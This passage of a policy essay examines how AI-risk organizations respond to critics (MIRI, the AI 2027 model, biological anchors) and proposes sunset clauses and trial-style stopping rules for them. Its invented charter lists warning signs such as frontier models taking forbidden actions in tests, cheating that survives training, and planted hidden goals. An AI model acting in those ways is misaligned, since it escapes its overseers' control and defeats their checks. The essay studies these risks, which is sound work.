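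This refusal was not thesis lock-in, because the institute had more reason to reject Karnofsky's best-known objection than any of his others. Karnofsky later came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and by 2026 AI companies were rapidly building and selling agents.

The institute's plan did change within a year. MIRI (2013) announced that it would make research its only focus, spending less on outreach and more on the mathematics of Friendly AI. This addressed Karnofsky's complaint that most of its time went to activities other than its stated goal. Unlike Bourgon's later history, the announcement gave reasons. University centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing outreach with more prestige than MIRI could match, and mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they shared MIRI's worries. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented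 on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

Karnofsky does not appear among these reasons. MIRI's *2013 in Review* traces the cut in outreach to mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the institute's annual conference. The offer came soon after the critique, so the timing fits either explanation. The institute was already turning its rationality training into a separate organization when Karnofsky wrote, and its new plan put more money into the theory he had called most likely irrelevant. At most, he pushed MIRI towards work that outsiders could judge more easily, as he had recommended. He was still asking its leaders "Who's doing what?" at a meeting in October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

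### titotal and the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind the dates in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project had put the model's code online, about 300 lines, so titotal could run it. The model estimated the arrival date of the "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

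The main objection concerned the growth of METR's time horizon. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave a probability of about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1 and the one after that 3.6. An endless series of such doublings adds up to a finite time:

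4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its value today. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most common predicted date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

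A defender can say that the curve only has to hold for a few years, and titotal acknowledged this. Several smaller points left less room for argument:

- The group had circulated a graph of its superexponential forecast that did not come from the model. Lifland compared it with actual simulation runs and agreed that it was unrepresentative.
- The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to find when AIs would match the best humans. The code ignored that curve and used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.
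- One argument for superexponential growth was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would, if anything, make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove it.
- Run backwards, the model had AI research going about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%.

titotal made a mistake too, accusing the group of leaving the chosen RE-Bench dates out of the write-up, and withdrew the charge on finding them in a table.

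Nobody had asked for the critique, but the AI Futures Project awarded titotal $500 for it under its bounty programme for corrections. Lifland had also checked a draft for factual errors. Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, he admitted some mistakes and a good deal of unclear writing, but held that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the group's median date, but later struck that out and added that the resulting changes plausibly would.

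That July, Lifland moved his dates later and gave corrections from titotal, an outside critic, as one reason. It is hard to say how much they influenced him. A revision he made to the model before the critique appeared had already moved his median for the superhuman coder about two years later, though titotal had been writing to the group for some weeks by then. The revision let the 10% figure vary, as titotal had wanted. It also raised to about 90% the probability that growth would eventually become superexponential, which titotal thought made no sense.

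The group's forecasters gave their full answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, rejected most of the criticisms, and denied that the errors added up to a "bad" model. titotal had objected above all to people basing life decisions on the model. The forecasters replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes" and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone, and they compared the exercise to war-gaming an invasion of Taiwan. This defends modelling in general but does not address the complaint that readers could not tell how much of the result came from data and how much from the forecasters' own guesses.

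That month the group also replaced its old models with a single one covering both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff after it. The new model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, so the disputed assumption remains as a visible input. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI barely moved, which suggests they were not simply reading their dates off the model, as titotal had suspected. In his August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland was still discussing when time horizons become infinite.

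Open code made this criticism possible. *The practical value of flawed models*, by another user who had tried the simulation, supports titotal's main point. That user had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strange the curve was or found most of the other problems. Finding them took an unusually stubborn sceptic with more than a few spare hours.

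### Yudkowsky and the biological anchors

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay attacked Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast more broadly. He argued that people had been deriving dates for AI from the brain's computing power for decades, and that this had never worked because an engineered AI need not use computation the way an evolved brain does. During the December 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, he wrote that the essay had "roughly zero impact" on the funder. He had expected this, and had therefore put no more effort into an organization he considered irredeemably broken.

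Cotra's account of her revision mostly supports him. Her 2022 update moved her median date earlier, as he wanted, but mainly because she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. She kept the method he thought worthless and changed some of its inputs. One participant in the 2025 argument asked whether a funder that moves significantly in the right direction within two years can be hopeless. That's a fair question, though the funder's grants did not change when the date did.

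Kokotajlo had also worked through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing her inputs with ones he thought more correct and getting a median of about 2030. He regards his later forecasting as built on hers. Yudkowsky objected that if one spreadsheet can give either 2030 or 2050, the numbers must follow from intuition. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but granted that people generally do fit models to what they already believe. titotal made nearly the same complaint about AI 2027, although Yudkowsky thought the official dates were too late and titotal thought the early ones were unfounded.

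Nobody in 2021 could have checked whether Open Philanthropy's whole method was worthless, but critics could have disputed its inputs. The largest error later turned out to be in one of them, the rate of algorithmic progress. If a critic had published a more accurate figure for that rate, measurements would have confirmed it by 2025. Even if Yudkowsky's essay was right, Open Philanthropy could respond only by abandoning its framework or carrying on.

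### Which points the organizations conceded

Karnofsky and titotal each made some points that the organization accepted and others that it rejected. The table therefore lists their points separately.

| Criticism | Could anyone check it at the time? | Cost of conceding | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on management | Yes, from the accounts and plans | Low, since a new director could blame the past | Practices, mostly before he wrote |
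| Karnofsky on tools and Friendly AI | No | The institute's reason for its research | Nothing |
| titotal on the code and the graph | Yes, by running the code | $500 and some embarrassment | The write-up, and some of the dates |
| titotal on superexponential growth | The arithmetic, but not whether it mattered | Much of the case for 2027 | One more source of uncertainty |
| Yudkowsky on biological anchors | No | A published forecast that the funder had relied on | Nothing he can claim |

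No thesis changed in any of these cases. The points that won concessions were easy to check, and conceding them had little consequence, so the table cannot show which factor mattered more. GiveWell accepted an unsolicited deworming critique even though doing so affected millions of dollars of funding, which suggests that checkability mattered more. However, GiveWell had less to lose by changing its mind than MIRI did.

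The critic's relationship with the organization also seems to matter. Karnofsky could steer donors, and titotal had readers whom the AI Futures Project wanted to convince. Both showed a draft to the organization they were criticizing and got a detailed reply. Yudkowsky had given up on Open Philanthropy, and his own institute had taken its money, so he had little to offer it or threaten it with. He may have been right to expect little, but that expectation may also have helped bring about the result.

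Unsolicited criticism compares well with prizes in visible effect per dollar. The AI Futures Project paid $500 for corrections that helped move a published date, while the judges of Open Philanthropy's far more expensive contest reported no figures. But these three critiques are famous, and most unsolicited critics probably never get an answer. An organization could allow a fairer count by publishing a list of the serious criticisms it receives, with its reply to each and the date of any change. Organizations that think the risk is low have less to put on such a list, because few have published a calculation that a stranger could run.

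## Sunset clauses and stopping rules

An organization can usually ignore its critics because carrying on requires no decision. Anyone who wants it to stop has to make the case, often to people who would lose their jobs if it closed. A sunset clause reverses this default by closing the organization on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

A measure with a fixed expiry ends on schedule, and nobody plans to renew it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives an example from 1798, when Congress wrote the Sedition Act to lapse at the end of John Adams's presidency. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of laws Congress passes limit their own duration.

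An organization under periodic review closes only if it fails to win renewal. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, McMurtry (2002) identifies two components of the sunset process: a threat of elimination that forces legislators to act, and guidelines for evaluating past performance.

A foundation can also spend down its endowment, since one that lives off its investments could otherwise last forever without having to persuade anyone. The businessman Julius Rosenwald required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. Spending down limits how long money can be spent on a founder's mistake. But the trustees can hold the same belief until the last grant, and a deadline may make them less willing to wait for evidence.

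Periodic review is the only one of these arrangements that obliges anyone to ask whether the organization should still exist. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977.

### The Texas record

Each agency in the Texas system has an expiry date in law and closes on that date unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it. Each renewal can last up to 12 years, according to FindLaw's *Texas Government Code § 325.015*. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators, two members of the public and about 30 staff, reviews the agency first. The staff first ask whether the state still needs the agency, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*. Their review takes three to eight months, and they publish a report and hold a public hearing before the commission votes. An agency that is not renewed gets a year to wind up its affairs.

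The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has conducted 603 reviews, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, equal to about 7% of the number of reviews, and another 54 while moving or merging their functions. The rate is somewhat higher among agencies at risk of abolition, since a few bodies, such as river authorities, undergo review but can't be abolished by it.

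Other states have similar records. Baugus and Bose collected 505 recent reviews from 11 states and found that 21% ended in closure. Most of the closures were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%. Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware and Arizona closed nothing in a combined 48 reviews.

A low closure rate might only mean that most agencies are useful. Reviews do change the agencies that survive. About 80% of the commission's recommendations to the Legislature since 2001 have become law. In a small, admittedly unscientific sample of 15 reports from several states, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes, five without, two abolitions and one deferral. In the terms used for AI organizations, sunset reviews often change the plan but seldom end the enterprise.

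Closing an agency also tends to leave its work in place. In 2025 the Legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass its renewal bill, after reviewers found that the commission had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. A separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. The lottery is due for a limited review in the 2028–29 budget period.

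Legislators can also postpone the decision to keep or abolish an agency, as they did in Texas in 2007 when they extended one office for two years, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007). They can also change any agency's sunset date in any session. Reviews take hundreds or thousands of hours of work. By 1982, 36 states had some version of sunset, but five had repealed their laws by 2010, and Florida repealed its law in 2011.

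The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* summarizes a newer study by one of the institute's own researchers. The study associates agency reviews with a 27 to 60% rise in economic output per person, which is far too much to credit to closing some state boards. It also concludes, more believably, that a sunset clause matters only if people expect the expiry to happen. If a nonprofit's trustees renew it every five years by a show of hands, nobody expects it to close, so the clause doesn't matter.

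In the Texas system, the legislators who vote on an agency don't work there, and most lose little if it closes. An AI organization would find this advantage hard to copy, because the trustees who vote on renewal at a small nonprofit may include the founder, the largest donor and friends of both.

### Campaigns that closed when they said they would

The closest parallel to an AI risk organization is the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations and the World Bank helped to create in February 1999. Its job was to coordinate national repairs to the many computers that stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. The center planned to disband on 1 March 2000.

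In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said that the full extent of the threat "will never be known", because people had fixed the most critical problems in time. Critics were already saying that the world had overspent, since countries that spent little seemed to fare about as well as those that spent a lot. The center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems, ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center replied that countries more dependent on computers had more to fix, and that those starting late could use better tools and other people's findings. The cost of repairing a line of code had fallen from a dollar or two to a few pennies.

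That explanation is plausible, but the center was judging its own work. A quiet New Year was about equally likely whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small, so it was weak evidence for either. The center closed without having to settle the question. An AI organization that helped bring about a successful moratorium would face the same difficulty, since the world would look much the same whether the moratorium had prevented a catastrophe or there had been none to prevent.

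Jubilee 2000, a British-led coalition of churches and aid agencies, disbanded as planned although its work was unfinished. It began in 1996 to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by 2000, and more than 20 million people signed its petition. By December 2000, creditors had scheduled the cancellation of about a third of the $300 billion it wanted written off, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 Will Disband as Planned* (2000).

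Some members wanted to continue. *Third world debt may soon lose the spotlight* (2000), a Guardian article by Charlotte Denny reposted by Probe International, reported that campaigners in poor countries felt their northern partners were abandoning them. Jubilee's leaders kept the deadline, which had given the campaign its edge, because they thought extending it would damage their credibility. Its deputy director, Adrian Lovett, said that "you can't turn a sprint into a marathon". He then led Drop the Debt, a short campaign aimed at the G8 summit the following July, while the director, Ann Pettifor, took over a longer-term support unit called Jubilee Plus. According to *Jubilee Debt Campaign*, the successor organizations helped win the further debt relief that the G7 announced at Gleneagles.

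Freedom to Marry, an American campaign for same-sex marriage, promised to close once it succeeded. In January 2015 its founder, Evan Wolfson, told staff that they would be paid for at least three months after the Supreme Court ruled, so they would have time to look for other jobs. The Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide that June. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015) reports that the group turned off its donation button and planned to give its leftover money to partner organizations. Freedom to Marry's last day of business was 29 February 2016, according to the Dallas Voice.

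Freedom to Marry's decision to close at that point was unusual. The Human Rights Campaign, a larger group, moved on to other issues without shrinking, according to WEAA's *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next For Gay Rights Groups?* (2015). The March of Dimes had similarly turned to birth defects after helping to end polio. Some observers worried that Freedom to Marry was leaving too soon, as Reason's *Gay Marriage* reports. A sociologist pointed out that some southern schools resisted integration for years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregation.

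Several of Freedom to Marry's staff also stayed together, joining Freedom for All Americans, a new anti-discrimination campaign that started in the old group's New York office.

These closures were easier than an AI organization's would be. Nobody had to judge whether the time had come, because a date or a court ruling settled it. When the founders promised to close, nobody's salary yet depended on staying open, and staff had time to plan. Most importantly, none of the organizations had to admit that its cause mattered less than it had thought. Freedom to Marry closed because it had won, the Y2K center closed because its date had passed, and Jubilee 2000 could say that it had changed the debate.

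An AI organization could similarly promise to close once it achieves its goal. A group that campaigns for an international moratorium could promise to close within a year of a treaty entering into force, and a lobby group that wants one federal law to replace the states' AI rules could promise to close within a year of Congress passing it. These promises would not address thesis lock-in, where the organization is wrong about the danger, because no treaty or law will establish that superintelligence is safe.

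The two strategy documents MIRI published in 2024 set no date or condition for closing MIRI itself. PauseAI's proposed pause would end when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI, but PauseAI itself would not necessarily close then. Other groups may have sunset clauses in their charters or grant agreements. They would be exceptions among charities, many of whose boards leave closure out of even their scenario planning, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash*.

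Organizations concerned with AI risk have closed for reasons unrelated to whether their beliefs about AI were right. The Future Fund ended with FTX's bankruptcy. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, after its host faculty at Oxford had stopped it from hiring and raising money.

### Boards that watch clinical trials

Medical researchers have a more exact way of deciding when to stop. If a trial continues after a treatment has proved harmful, patients suffer for nothing, and if it stops early because of a chance result, doctors may prescribe something useless. The researchers have often spent years on the treatment, which may bias their judgment, so many trials have a data monitoring committee review the interim results.

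The protocol for one trial of newborn care, *Community health and medical provision*, shows the usual separation between the research team and the committee that reviews interim results. The committee consists of a statistician and clinicians with no part in the trial. The trial's own statistician prepares the interim figures for the committee, and no one else on the research team sees them.

The committee also needs to agree beforehand on a boundary, a result strong enough to justify stopping. The usual standard in medicine is a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a useless treatment would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in twenty. But if the committee applied that standard both halfway through and at the end, a useless treatment would have two chances to pass by luck and would do so about 8% of the time.

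To correct for this, the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, a trial of whether treating a common infection in pregnancy prevents premature birth, sets the p-value threshold at 0.0031 for the halfway analysis and 0.0497 for the final one, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

In a hypothetical trial, 50 of 500 untreated women have given birth early by the halfway point. The treatment would look effective under the ordinary standard if 32 or fewer of the 500 treated women had given birth early, but the halfway boundary requires 25 or fewer. With 30, the result would be encouraging and the trial would continue.

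A simpler boundary, the Haybittle–Peto rule, allows stopping early only if the p-value falls below 0.001, which here means 22 or fewer. The *Antibiotic Review Kit for Hospitals (ARK-Hospital)* protocol uses it because the committee can then meet as often as the data require, without setting the number of meetings in advance. That would suit an organization that can't predict when evidence about AI will arrive.

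The committee's advice is usually not binding. In the antibiotic trial, the committee advises a steering committee, which decides. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) reports that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance likewise describes the committee's main job as making recommendations to the trial's sponsor. This is sensible because a boundary covers one measure, and the committee may also have to weigh side effects and results from other trials.

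Public disclosure limits a trial's sponsor. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) recommends that researchers state in the trial protocol who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) recommends that the published report also explain the stopping guidelines. A sponsor can still override its committee, but readers can compare what it did with those guidelines.

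An AI organization could adopt most of this. It could appoint outsiders, write down the stopping boundary, set the dates of their reviews, and publish their advice. It could not hide the interim results from its staff, because news about AI is public. It would also have much weaker data. A trial produces hundreds of comparable births, while an organization assessing whether AI is dangerous gets a few dozen ambiguous events a year, many of them from related models. Stopping would also be harder, because an organization whose thesis proves wrong may have nothing else to do, while a research team whose trial ends early can start another.

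### When a moratorium would end

Campaigns for a moratorium need a stopping rule that specifies when development could resume. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while companies and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols. It also said that anyone building powerful systems should first be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

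The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organized, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It set no minimum or maximum length for the prohibition.

MIRI proposes halting progress toward smarter-than-human AI until both humanity's knowledge and its justified confidence in that knowledge have "drastically changed", and people can keep such systems away from malicious or careless users.

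| Demand | What would end it | Date | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Shared protocols, and confidence that the risks are manageable | Six months at the earliest | The companies, with outside experts |
| 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | None | Not named |
| MIRI | Drastically better understanding, and security against misuse | None | Not named |

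The 2023 letter comes closest to a sunset clause, but its six months was a minimum, and the companies did not pause, so the period never began. The 2025 statement's conditions are easier to measure. A survey of a defined group of scientists could establish consensus if the organizers named the group and the percentage beforehand, and a vote or a poll could establish public support. Public support is little evidence of whether the technology is safe, but the statement includes it because the signatories think people should have a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

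*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* acknowledges in a footnote that regulators may find it hard to tell when it has become safe to proceed, which is a weakness in MIRI's condition for ending the moratorium. Nate Soares has proposed avoiding this problem by having researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work instead on copying human brains in software or raising human intelligence, where success is much easier to recognize. He and Yudkowsky believe that people should not attempt the technical problem of alignment at their present level of ability. For them, ending the moratorium therefore probably depends on smarter humans, and any progress by current researchers would be unlikely to bring its end much closer.

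MIRI could fairly reply that setting an end date would be reckless. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a moratorium that lapses because diplomats failed to agree on an extension is worse than one that lasts ten years too long. A government that thinks the danger is small would say that a ban without an end date will last longer than the reasons for it, as many state boards seem to have done. A sunset clause puts the burden on whichever side wants to change the default, so the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

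The argument for a moratorium with no end date does not apply to the organization that campaigns for it. Without contradicting itself, MIRI could demand such a ban and also agree to close in 2032 unless outsiders renewed its charter, because a treaty would stay in force without MIRI.

An organization may be able to rewrite its own stopping rule. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

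### An invented organization with all the parts

Suppose a nonprofit opens in January 2027 to campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. Its staff think there is a 60% chance that the technology will cause a catastrophe without one. The charter requires the nonprofit to close on 31 December 2031 unless a panel of three outsiders renews it. The nonprofit picks one member, a prominent critic picks another, and those two choose the third. Any change to the charter needs the panel's consent. A bank holds a year's salaries in trust so that staff can follow their consciences and have time to find other jobs if the panel decides against renewal.

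At the start, the nonprofit and the critic register forecasts of three warning signs. The nonprofit estimates how likely each sign is if the danger is real, and the critic estimates how likely each is if the danger is small.

| Warning sign by the end of 2031 | If the danger is real | If the danger is small |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models take forbidden actions in a larger share of private test runs than in 2027 | 70% | 30% |
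| Training a model out of one kind of cheating leaves the other kinds as common as before | 60% | 30% |
| Tools that read a model's internals fail a blind test at finding planted goals | 80% | 40% |

The panel decides which signs have appeared, including hard cases like the Grok outburst, which the AI Futures Project left undecided. Bayes' rule then updates the nonprofit's starting odds of 1.5 to 1. The first sign multiplies the odds by 70/30 if it appears and by 30/70 if it doesn't, and the others work the same way.

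Under the charter, the panel renews the nonprofit for five years if the probability is above 50%. If the probability is between 20% and 50%, the nonprofit gets two years on half its budget and must register new forecasts. If the probability is below 20%, the nonprofit closes within a year.

| Signs that appear | Probability afterwards | Result | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if the danger is small |
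|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Close | 2% | 29% |
| One | 30–42% | Two years, half budget | 19% | 45% |
| Two or three | 70–93% | Renew for five years | 79% | 26% |

If forbidden actions have become more common, cheating has proved hard to train away and the tools have failed, the staff were right to worry and the panel renews the nonprofit. If all three signs are absent, the panel closes it, even if the staff still feel that the danger is there, because they agreed in 2027 on what these results would mean. If the results are mixed, the panel gives the nonprofit more time, with new questions and less money, rather than fully renewing it or closing it on thin evidence. The Texas legislators' two-year extension was similar but lacked those conditions.

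The table also shows that the rule is lenient. If the danger is small, the nonprofit has only a 29% chance of closing at its first review. A stricter charter would catch more mistakes but would also close more organizations that were right. Medical researchers make the same tradeoff when they choose a p-value threshold.

An organization that thinks the risk is low could use the same questions. Suppose a lobby group that opposes AI regulation starts with a risk estimate of 2%. All three signs would raise the estimate to 16%, while any two would leave it at about 5% or less. If the group's charter requires it to close when the estimate exceeds 10%, it has a 34% chance of closing if the danger is real and a 4% chance if the danger is small. This rule is about as lenient as the one for the campaigners.

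The figures are simplified. The signs probably depend on one another, since a company careless about one kind of misbehavior may be careless about the rest, in which case the panel should give them less weight. The nonprofit could also protect itself by giving each sign the same probability as the critic does, so that no result could change its estimate. A good panel would refuse to register such questions, although a nonprofit that shares MIRI's fear of patient AIs might sincerely have few others to offer.

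The hardest objection is that the rule could close a nonprofit that is right about the danger. On these numbers, such a nonprofit has a 2% chance of closing at its first review. Later reviews are safer if the panel starts each one from the probability it reached at the last, because a nonprofit that had reached 93% would still be at 53% after a second review with no signs. But even an 11% chance of catastrophe is very high, and most people would want someone working on a danger that likely.

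The charter can partly meet this objection by separating the organization from the cause. When the nonprofit closes, its remaining money could go to work that makes sense at 11%, such as testing models or developing the tools that passed the blind test. Jubilee 2000's successors kept campaigning and won more debt relief, but they lost a famous name, and Denny reported that keeping supporters in touch and organized would be harder without it. Oxfam, Christian Aid and other large charities also backed them. The few groups that campaign for an AI moratorium have no such backing, so closing one by mistake would do more harm, and their charters should probably require stronger evidence before closure.
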